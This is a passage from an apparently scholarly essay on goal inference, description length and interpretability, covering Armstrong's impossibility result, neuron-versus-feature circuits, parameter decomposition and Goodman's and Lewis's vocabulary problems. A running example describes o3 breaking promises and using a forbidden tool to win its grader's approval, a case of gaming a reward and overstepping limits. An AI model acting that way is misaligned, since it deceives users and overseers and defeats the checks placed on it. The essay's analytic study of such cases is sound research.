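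In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong imagines an alien who studies people and concludes that they, like members of its own species, are sincere when they speak in public under strong emotion. The alien finds plenty of support for this, since people praise the powerful in public, obey them, and mock them only in private. Calmly explaining the mistake in private doesn't work, because the alien regards calm, private speech as insincere. Someone who calmly plans and then gives an emotional public speech about the mistake will seem odd and inauthentic.

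Even if a theory of mind is built into the description language and adds nothing to the length, the shortest pair may not be the right one. The degenerate pairs can still be described with only the behavior and a short wrapper. The sensible pair becomes about as short as they are, so a few bits of notation determine their ranking. The theory of mind can reliably select the sensible pair only if it is used as a rule that excludes the other pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong call such rules normative assumptions, and they hold that no amount of observation can supply them.

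Existing methods for inferring goals rely on assumptions of this kind. Many assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often and make their mistakes at random. A machine with this assumption that sees someone eat cake every midnight will conclude that the person values cake at midnight. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, has the same difficulty. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that it requires a model of how people's goals produce the preferences they express. They study whether influencing people can make their expressed preferences fit the model better.

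Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, is more optimistic about inferring goals from behavior alone. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) acknowledges that any policy is perfect for a utility function that rewards following it, but Kosoy disagrees with Mindermann and Armstrong that this makes the inference impossible. People often change their behavior after learning that it was irrational, and Kosoy takes this as a sign that the original behavior was an error and not part of what they wanted. This seems a sensible way to identify mistakes, but treating the later behavior as closer to the person's goals is another normative assumption. A complete policy already includes what people do after such a lesson, so all five pairs can accommodate the change.

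### From people to other systems

The proofs require only situations, actions and a policy, so they apply to language models as well as people. A situation can include everything that has happened so far. For a language model, it is the text up to that point, and the action is the next token. A model that picks tokens at random also fits if the random numbers come from a fixed generator. For o3, "It wants its grader's approval" therefore has a rival explanation of similar length, "It wants its grader's disapproval and always goes about it the wrong way."

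The conjecture is harder to extend to AI systems, because its support comes from human biases and human disagreements about rationality. For some AI systems it is probably false. A simple chess program may consist of a search procedure, which is a planner, and a formula that scores positions, which is a reward. Its source code may be close to the shortest way to generate its moves, and a degenerate pair would only wrap more code around it. For a large neural network, nobody knows whether any planner-reward pair is close to the minimum length. People who interpret such a network with a theory of mind that evolved for other people may also be making the alien's mistake.

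The result also limits attempts to measure how goal-directed a system is. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes subtracting the complexity of the simplest utility function that fits an agent's behavior from the complexity of the behavior. A utility function that rewards the agent for doing whatever it does always fits, so the difference can never be far below zero. It also can't be much more than the length of the planner, as in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures goal-directedness relative to a particular utility function or a chosen class of them. This makes the assumption explicit, because someone has to decide which goals belong in the class.

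### Looking inside

The theorem assumes that the observer sees only behavior, which shows how the planner responds to a single reward function. With access to a network's internals, researchers may be able to change the reward. Suppose the snack choices came from a program with a stored table of values, and researchers edited the table to favor cake at every meal. The sensible pair predicts cake, cake, fruit, since the program still chooses badly at midnight. The greedy pair predicts cake every time. If the planner doesn't depend on its reward, the choices stay the same. An experiment like this could distinguish these three explanations, while observing the original behavior could not.

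It couldn't distinguish a pair from its negation, because the same stored numbers can represent how much the program wants something or how much it wants to avoid it. In a discussion after Armstrong's talk on the paper, the AI researcher Daniel Filan suggested a richer notion of preference, in which preferring something makes an agent more inclined to choose it. That would exclude the snack-eater who wants cake but usually takes fruit. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion was necessary, but said that the assumptions made so far were far from sufficient.

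In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong gives an example of what internals can reveal. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who looks confident, and she has a strong hand. In one version of her algorithm, she judges from Bob's manner that she will probably lose, and folds because she calls only when she expects to win. In another, she judges from her cards that she will probably win, and folds because she wants to lose and please Bob. Reading the code seems to show which of these opposite reasons led her to fold.

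But this reading depends on what the variables mean. If Alice thinks Bob looks confident when he is bluffing, the number that seemed to predict a loss predicts a win, and the first version is also folding in order to lose. Armstrong suggests checking how the number changes when Bob reveals his cards. If it becomes a better predictor of who wins, it is probably an estimate of Alice's chances. A variable that keeps getting less accurate is harder to interpret, and its connections to the rest of the program may be the only evidence of what it means.

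In the talk, Armstrong used a diagram of an agent to show that even complete access to its internals leaves some freedom in deciding what counts as its preferences. Observations feed into a "knowledge" module and a "preferences" module, and both feed into the choice of action. Without the labels, the wiring doesn't show which module is which. One can also redraw the boundaries so that nearly the whole algorithm counts as knowledge and very little as preferences. Armstrong still expects internal access to help, because researchers who can identify some components directly should need fewer labeled examples for the rest.

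In *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice*, Armstrong calls inferring human values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because researchers could extract the assumptions that people already share. A commenter objected that identifying those assumptions in a brain is just as hard as identifying the preferences. When Alice thinks about Bob, for example, her brain contains a model of what Bob wants, and an observer needs a way to tell that model apart from her own preferences. The same problem arises for o3. A network that predicts what its grader rewards has to represent the grader's preferences, and researchers who find that representation haven't yet shown that the network shares them.

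## Description length in circuit-level explanation

Researchers who look inside a network still have to choose a vocabulary, because they must decide what counts as one part. They can describe the same computation in terms of single neurons, learned combinations of neurons, or pieces of the network's weights, and one description can have a hundred times as many parts as another.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured such a difference in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The model's task was to choose the right verb form, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Each layer of the model contains an MLP block, which computes thousands of numbers (the activations of its neurons) and then mixes them into a shorter list of outputs. The team ranked units by their estimated influence on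 the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and replaced the others' activations with averages. If the model still preferred the right verb by the same margin, the remaining units formed a circuit for the task.

The circuit needed about 100 times as many units when it was built from the blocks' outputs as when it was built from neurons. The network and its behavior are the same either way, because the outputs are fixed mixtures of the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons give smaller circuits because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, while nothing in its design singles out the coordinates of the output.

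The size of a circuit also depends on the method researchers use to find it. With an older method of estimating influence, circuits made of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits made of learned features. With a newer method called RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results and the gap closed, so part of the features' apparent advantage came from the older method.

### Neurons or learned features

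Researchers get learned features by training a second network to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder approximates what an MLP block computes, using features in place of neurons.

Whether neurons or features give the shorter circuit description depends on what the reader already has. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so picking out 200 of them takes about 2,500 bits. Suppose 200 features from a transcoder dictionary of about a million did the job equally well. Picking them out takes about 2,750 bits, but a reader without the dictionary also needs two lists of 4,096 numbers for each feature, one for what it responds to and one for what it adds to the computation. At 16 bits a number, the lists for 200 features add about 26 million bits, so neurons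 give the shorter description for a reader who has only the network's weights. Each neuron has three such lists, which are part of those weights. A reader who has neither the weights nor the dictionary would need about 39 million bits for the lists of 200 neurons, so features give the shorter description.

| What the reader already has | 200 neurons | 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 2,500 bits | 26.2 million bits |
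| The network and the dictionary | 2,500 bits | 2,750 bits |
| Neither | 39.3 million bits | 26.2 million bits |

These three conditional complexities each take a different string as given, without counting its length, and features give the shortest description only in the last row. The dictionary's length can be divided among many circuits, as with the definitions of mental terms, but this helps less than one might hope because a dictionary of a million such features takes about 137 billion bits, more than the roughly 128 billion bits for the network itself.

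A circuit also includes connections. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that rewriting a network in terms of features turns its weights into "virtual weights" between pairs of features. The features share a channel with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so some pairs may have large virtual weights that are useless or even harmful to the model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens. In an invented example, if 10,000 features in one layer connect to 10,000 in the next and only 1% of those 100 million connections matter, specifying which ones takes about 8 million bits.

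Despite these differences, neurons and features can lead to the same higher-level account. Arora and colleagues traced how a version of Llama works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons by automatic tracing and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features in a different model. Manipulating five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

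This is good evidence that the step from Dallas to Texas is not an artifact of the chosen units. But the six-group account is short partly because it omits 234 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Choosing parts by description length

If the choice of parts affects the length of a description, researchers can choose the parts that make it shortest. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied this idea to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression*. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, who must be able to rebuild them with an error below ε. The message contains the active features, their strengths, and a decoder that turns features back into activations. The description length is the number of bits in the whole message, and the best autoencoder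 is the one with the shortest message among those that meet the error limit.

Researchers had usually asked for sparsity, meaning few active features at a time, but a useless dictionary can be very sparse. Suppose (with invented numbers) that there are a million activations of 4,000 numbers each, at 16 bits a number. A dictionary with a separate feature for every activation is as sparse as possible, since only one feature is active at a time, and naming that feature takes 20 bits. But the decoder has to contain all million activations, which takes 64 billion bits, as much as the original data. A dictionary of 16,384 features might need 20 of them for each activation. Naming each active feature takes 14 bits and giving its strength takes 8, so the activations take 440 million bits, and the decoder takes about 1 billion. The total is about 1.5 billion bits, less than a fortieth of what the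 first dictionary needs, even though each activation uses 20 features instead of one.

The number of bits still depends on how much error is tolerated and whether that error is measured in the activations or by the damage to the network's predictions. The count also assumes that the friend receiving the message knows how to use a decoder. *Interpretability as Compression* treats the feature vectors and their activations as the explanation, so the message contains only numbers and the count leaves out the bits needed to say what a feature means.

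Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the minimum description length principle to a network's weights. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered over many neurons in several layers. The paper argues that a single direction in the space of all the network's weights still holds the fact, and that removing that direction should not change the network's output on inputs that don't involve the fact.

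Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components and trains the components to meet three requirements:

1. Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's original weights.
2. Minimality: on each input, the few components with the most estimated influence reproduce the network's output by themselves.
3. Simplicity: each active component has low rank and involves few layers.

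The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns it takes to build it. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but if its rank is 1, two lists of 4,000 numbers are enough to reproduce it. The simplicity requirement aims to reduce, for each input x,

Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_c,l),

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on x and 0 otherwise, and P_c,l is the part of component c in layer l. Since a rank can't change gradually during training, the method minimizes a smoother stand-in.

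For example, suppose a network stores 100 facts, each of which needs a rank-1 matrix in each of two layers. If the whole network is treated as one component, the total rank of the active components is 200 on every input. With one component per fact, the total is 2 on an input that involves one fact. Splitting each fact's component by layer also gives a total of 2, so the sum of ranks is the same for the last two options. By minimality, one component per fact is better, because one component is active instead of two.

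The method measures description length in components and ranks rather than bits. Researchers set the number of components that may be active, and the method trains on three separate losses, so it has no common unit for converting components into ranks. Counting ranks also assumes a particular vocabulary for describing components. A component that passes 4,000 numbers along unchanged has the maximum rank of 4,000, although a program that does the same thing takes only a few words.

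Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. One represented many features in a narrow layer, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, up to a small error. This shows that the requirements can identify the right parts in models where those parts are known. It is weaker evidence about large language models, where nobody knows the right parts and where the computation the method needs and its sensitivity to its settings become more serious problems.

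Later work on decomposition included a successor by Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey, and models trained from the start to have few connections. By late 2026, some of the ambition behind this work had faded. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team had long focused on breaking networks down into interpretable components, but has since moved much of its effort to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing a model's cognition at several levels of abstraction.

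### Representation cost and interpretation cost

*Interpretability as Compression* leaves out what the features mean, and so does parameter decomposition. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a May 2026 paper by Ward Gauderis, Thomas Dooms and colleagues, adds that missing part to the total. It represents a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box performs some calculation. The description length of an explanation is then

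L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I).

The representation cost L_rep covers the diagram and the calculation inside each box. The interpretation cost L_int covers the method I that translates those calculations into terms people understand. The explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct each box's calculation to within a tolerance. This excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every box.

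The paper calculates the first description length for a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and scores two animals and two colors. It counts 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. The table also shows the result if each box or wire takes 80 bits, enough for a ten-character name.

| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | At 16 bits per box or wire | At 80 bits per box or wire |
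|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits | 2,288 bits |
| Animal and color share an intermediate result | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits | 2,464 bits |
| Animal and color on separate paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits | 2,320 bits |

Which explanation is shortest depends on how many bits the code assigns to each box and wire, although according to the paper the direction of the inequalities matters more than the particular numbers of bits. Separate paths are always shorter than the shared version because they need fewer boxes, wires and weights. But the single box becomes the shortest of the three once a box or wire takes more than about 75 bits. So even the length that the paper calls objective varies with the code, just as the lengths of programs vary with the machine.

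Reducing the first cost can raise the second. For example, a network might become easier to write down if someone replaced parts that line up neatly with human concepts by parts that combine them in complicated ways. The paper's parsimony criterion therefore accepts a new decomposition M′ in place of M if and only if

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′, I) − L_int(M, I).

The criterion requires the bits saved on the diagram to at least equal any extra bits needed to interpret it. Going from one box to separate paths saves 352 bits under the original bit assignments, which is the length of 44 characters of English at 8 bits each. The criterion could therefore reject the separate paths if they needed one more sentence of explanation than the single box.

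This follows from adding the two costs, and applying it requires a number for each. The paper acknowledges that interpretation cost is subjective and depends on the interpreter's goals, assumptions and computing power. It also proves that the sum is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation, so a lower sum for one decomposition doesn't prove that its shortest explanation is shorter.

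### A code that ranks descriptions as people would

Because it is hard to measure how difficult a decomposition is to interpret, Gauderis and colleagues look for a condition that lets researchers ignore this difficulty. They find that researchers can do so if the code for the representation is *comonotonic*, meaning that whenever it makes one decomposition at least as short as another, people also find that decomposition at least as easy to interpret. With such a code, any change that shortens the representation satisfies the parsimony criterion.

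The proof takes one step. Under a comonotonic code, the interpretation cost doesn't rise when the representation gets shorter, so the left side of the criterion is at least zero and the right side is at most zero. The condition is useful because it requires only the right order, so nobody has to specify how many bits of effort it takes to understand a neuron.

In the paper, the hope that such codes exist rests on explanatory optimism, a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Roughly, it holds that people can understand most of the important behavior of an intelligent system with a suitable kind of knowledge. If a network succeeds by using the same regularities that people use to think about a task, compression should reveal parts that people recognize. A code can incorporate this hope by giving short descriptions to sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical decompositions.

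None of this solves the vocabulary problem, because a code can meet the condition only if someone has already ranked the decompositions by how easily people understand them. If one person finds decomposition A easier to interpret than B, and another finds B easier than A, no code is comonotonic for both. Giving A and B the same description length doesn't help, because the condition would then require both people to find them equally easy. The formal result specifies the condition, but researchers must still test with human readers whether their code meets it.

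Researchers could test a code by asking people to predict a network's behavior from several decompositions and checking whether people predict better from those with shorter descriptions under that code. Codes that favor sparsity or low rank might pass this test for some readers and tasks. The result would be evidence about those readers, so it would be a reasonable but not neutral basis for choosing a code.

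The paper stresses that its theorems don't assume explanatory optimism. It argues that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, a comonotonic code will offer no successful compression, and this failure will show that there is no simpler interpretation. That inference holds only if the search was exhaustive. No general method can find the shortest decomposition, so in practice a failure may mean that nobody has yet found a shorter one.

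The paper cites another theorem, which shows that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into small functions, each with only a few inputs, and that the number of these functions grows only polynomially. So a diagram of simple boxes need not be exponentially large. It can still be far too large to read, and the theorem doesn't imply that the boxes will correspond to anything people have words for. The paper also notes that its measure assumes unlimited computing power, which people lack, and suggests epiplexity as a future replacement.

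### How many explanations fit one small network

Description length would still be a useful tie-breaker if only a few circuit-level accounts fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the accounts that fit a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

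They first searched for circuits by testing every sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that the gates' values always matched the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit, not counting those that merely swap the labels 0 and 1.

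They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. They counted 56 formulas for XOR for a network of this depth and tested two of them on this network. A match had to hold under interventions, meaning that if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm changes its answer, the corresponding change to the neurons must change the network's answer in the same way. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each of the two formulas tested.

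The two searches together found 45,702 explanations, so specifying one of them takes about 15.5 bits. Specifying the behavior they all explain, a yes or no for each of four possible inputs, takes 4 bits.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, so many of the 45,702 explanations may differ only in which neurons they name. But the 159 matches include two different algorithms, and both pass every causal test that the method applies.

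As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. The team could not enumerate the explanations for a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

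Méloux and colleagues doubt that Occam's razor can decide between competing explanations. They ask whether a completely different explanation should be dismissed because it has one more node, and they report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. When explanations do differ in the number of gates, their ranking can depend on which gates are allowed. For example, XOR can be computed as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

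| Basic gates | "Either, but not both" | "One without the other" |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 gates | 5 gates |
| WITHOUT, OR, NOT | 4 gates | 3 gates |

Here "A WITHOUT B" means that A is true and B is false. In the second vocabulary, "both" is written as "A WITHOUT NOT B". It therefore takes two gates instead of one, while "the first without the second" takes one instead of two. Engineers use both kinds of gate, so neither vocabulary is as contrived as one that contains "grue".

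The team also considers dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Similarly, any of several explanations may be enough to predict and control a network, but a researcher still can't tell which algorithm the network runs, because the evidence supports more than one answer.

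### Maps that find any algorithm in any network

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues kept these rules simple by assigning ranges of neuron activations to 0 or 1. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the rules, which they call alignment maps, can be as complicated as one likes.

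Two of the assumptions are, roughly, that different inputs produce different activations and that every output can be produced by some set of activations. If both hold, the activations contain enough information to recover the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate any intermediate value the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm, much as a rigged universal machine can contain the results of a million coin tosses.

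Experiments show that this can happen with maps that researchers can train. One task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave the keys to" with the right name. Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights, which can't do this, and found maps under which the models matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of interventions. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task either. In a simpler task, judging whether pairs of items are equal, nonlinear maps reached over 80% on random networks.

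Minimum description length suggests fixing this by counting the map as part of the explanation. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this approach. The maps needed for a perfect match became less complex as training progressed, so penalizing complexity could help distinguish a network that has learned an algorithm from one that hasn't. But they see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Measuring both in bits provides a way to make that trade, but the number of bits in a map depends on the language used to write it.

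In practice, most researchers have allowed only linear maps, which can only scale activations and add them together. This restriction blocks the general proof, but it is not the same as a limit on length. A linear map that rotates 4,000 activations has about 8 million adjustable numbers. A nonlinear map could leave half of the activations unchanged and shift the other half by amounts that a small network with 100 neurons calculates from the first half. This map is also reversible, and it has only about 400,000 weights. It might not be powerful enough to find an algorithm in a random network, but the linear rule forbids it even though it is 20 times shorter by this count. The rule is based on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always do so.

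### The dispute over neurons in late 2026

For several years, most interpretability researchers preferred learned features to neurons because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations (its two "poles") separately, and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

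A neuron in an early image network famously responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. "Cat or car" and "V shape" may describe the same activations, but only "cat or car" looks like a gerrymandered predicate. Cammarata also describes a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the final neuron would find no common feature in the text, but the neuron's development during training connects these cases.

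The length of a circuit-level account depends partly on how many jobs each neuron is counted as having. If a network has a million neurons with two poles each, and each pole has one job with a 30-character label, the labels take 480 million bits at 8 bits per character. If a stricter standard splits each job into three, they take 1.44 billion. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on "what you view as 'one thing'" and on how far one looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the exact number and cares more about why certain things share a neuron.

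A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested short English descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture most of what the neurons do, but a complete account would need more bits for corrections.

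Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's specialized blocks on each token (a word or word fragment) raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. That leaves 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. But the 320 change with the text, and recording only which neurons are active takes about 1,600 bits per layer for each token.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons, however, is about 20 times as high in the largest. Larger models look cleaner if one measures the share and more complicated if one measures the number. For description length the number matters more, because an account has to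 mention each active neuron, while it can leave out the inactive ones together.

Other critics question how much the results establish. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. A low average error can also hide failures on rare inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, so the choice of prompts matters. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that for AlexNet, an older image classifier, explanations based on principal components (the directions in which activations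 vary most) are more complete and easier to interpret than those based on neurons.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap reached a conclusion closer to Cammarata's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They read these contributions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to find out which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The description of such a fact in terms of neurons is therefore long but readable.

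Neurons are a practical vocabulary because they come with the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* used them to detect harmful text without training a dictionary or labeling examples. The neurons generally worked better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has either one job or two, depending on how it is described. It adds the name "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also when it concerns John the Evangelist. A description based on the neuron's inputs has to list two unrelated jobs, while one based on its output needs only "add John", which takes a few characters. Switching the neuron off can test whether it matters in both cases, but can't show whether to count them as one job or two.

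## Proposals for choosing a vocabulary

Whether the "John" neuron has one function or two depends on which terms we treat as basic. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers have proposed several ways to choose basic terms without picking the ones that make a favorite explanation short. We can compare the proposals by applying each to the same behavior, o3 breaking promises after reading that its grader rewards finishing the task.

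The mentalistic account is that o3 does what it believes its grader rewards. Nobody has traced a circuit for this behavior, so the circuit-level account here is hypothetical. It describes how 20 features, some for the grader and some for the promise, lead o3 to use the forbidden tool.

### Words with a track record

Goodman answered his grue puzzle by looking at how often people have projected a predicate, that is, extended it to new cases. The more they have projected it, or another predicate that applies to exactly the same things, the more entrenched it is. People have often projected "green" but almost never "grue." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, when two conflicting hypotheses fit the past equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some support, no counterexamples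 and some cases left to examine, and if better entrenched hypotheses override all its rivals.

"Believes" and "rewards" are among the best entrenched words in English, while the name of a feature that researchers found last year has hardly any history of use. Goodman's rule therefore favors the mentalistic account of o3 if the two accounts disagree about a new kind of prompt. If they agree about every prompt, the rule doesn't rank them, because it applies only to hypotheses that conflict. The circuit-level account may be better entrenched than it looks, because Goodman lets a predicate inherit entrenchment from the predicate it derives from. A feature that researchers define as "detects promises" could therefore inherit some entrenchment from the word "promise".

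But the record of "believes" comes almost entirely from talk about people and animals. We could define another word, "believes*", that applies to people and animals that have beliefs but never to machines. Every past success of "believes" with people and animals was also a success of "believes*". If machines have no beliefs, the two words apply to the same things and are equally entrenched. So we can't tell whether "believes" has the better record until we know whether it is true of machines, which is what we wanted the record to help us decide.

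A defender of entrenchment could count only projections onto AI systems. The record of these is short, but it grows whenever someone uses a model's supposed beliefs to predict what it will do in a new test. This version of the rule is more sensible, but circuit terms can build the same kind of record. Researchers could then compare how often each vocabulary's predictions came true, and the age of the words would no longer matter.

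### Natural properties

David Lewis encountered the vocabulary problem in a theory of the laws of nature. On this theory, the laws are the axioms of whichever system of truths best balances simplicity and strength. Lewis noticed that a bad choice of vocabulary makes simplicity trivial to achieve. Take any theory, however complicated, and let F be a predicate that applies to everything in a world where the theory is true and to nothing in any other world. The theory can then be stated as "Everything is F."

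Lewis's remedy was to allow only basic terms that refer to perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge. Loewer (2007), in *Laws and Natural Properties*, describes these as an elite class of properties that "cut nature at its joints". "Belief" and "feature" don't qualify, so both accounts of o3 would need translating into physics. Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, point out that Malthus's law is no longer simple after such a translation. The law says that a population of rabbits, for example, grows exponentially by default, but in physical terms "rabbit" becomes an enormous list of alternative arrangements of particles. Nobody could write out such a list for either account of o3. The circuit-level account would probably have the shorter translation, since its list would cover only machines that do o3's arithmetic,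 while beliefs also occur in brains.

Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, discusses Bas van Fraassen's objection that nobody could tell which properties are natural. If scientists had the best theory in natural terms and a newcomer offered a simpler and more informative one in other terms, they would gladly adopt it. A defender can reply that Lewis was defining laws, not telling scientists how to find them, and that a successful theory is our best guide to which properties are natural. That may save the definition, but we would then learn which terms are natural only after choosing a theory, which doesn't help people who are still choosing between two accounts of o3.

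Callender and Cohen do without natural properties. In their view, each choice of basic kinds has its own best system and its own laws, so ecology can have laws that physics lacks. *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System* (Demarest and Wilhelm 2026) still lists this approach among the main variants. Their approach allows a good theory of o3 in terms of beliefs and another in terms of features, without ranking one above the other. "Everything is F" is the best system relative to F, but Callender and Cohen set it aside because scientists don't care about F. With o3, people care about both beliefs and features, because a user wants to know whether it will keep a promise and an engineer wants to know which components to change.

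Wheeler thinks people need some way to compare theories across vocabularies, and proposes one based on translation programs. Researcher A has a theory T_A, written in A's language. Researcher B has a theory T_B in another language, and P is a program that translates from B's language into A's. A compares the lengths of

T_A and T_B + P,

both as programs that reproduce the data A cares about. If T_B + P is shorter, A has to admit that B's theory is better, even by A's own standards.

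In the invented comparison of two-part codes, each researcher keeps their own account before any outputs are encoded, because the rival account is longer once it includes its definitions. After a million outputs, the circuit-level account is shorter even in mental terms, so the researcher who thinks in those terms has to switch. Wheeler's test therefore settles a dispute when one account is shorter by more than the length of the definitions needed to translate it. Otherwise, both sides can keep their own theories. Wheeler acknowledges that some theories will tie, and suggests comparing how well each fits with other theories that both sides accept.

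Wheeler dismisses "Everything is F" because nobody can write a program that translates it into the terms of current science. A circuit researcher could dismiss the mentalistic account for a similar reason, since nobody can write a compact program that derives o3's outputs from its beliefs. However, people can work out what a reward-seeker would probably do in a new test, while "Everything is F" gives them no basis for a prediction. This difference concerns the theories' usability rather than their length.

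In *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018) argue that perverse vocabularies are less dangerous than Lewis thought, and that we can deal with them without natural properties or relativized systems. Even if they are right about F, we still have to choose between beliefs and features, because neither vocabulary is perverse.

### Shorter for whom

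Another option is to give up on a neutral vocabulary and count only the information that a particular reader doesn't already have. The natural measure is then conditional complexity, K(account|y), where y is what the reader already knows. Suppose the 20 features come from a dictionary of 10 million, and a reader without the dictionary needs 8,192 numbers of 16 bits to define each feature. The table leaves out the connections between features, which would lengthen the circuit-level account for every reader.

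| What the reader already has | "It is a reward-seeker" | The 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| English | 168 bits | 2.6 million bits |
| English and the dictionary | 168 bits | 404 bits |
| The dictionary but no English | 168 bits plus a definition | 404 bits |

The third reader might be a program that monitors activations. The circuit-level account is shorter for this reader unless someone can define reward-seeking in under 236 bits, or about 30 characters.

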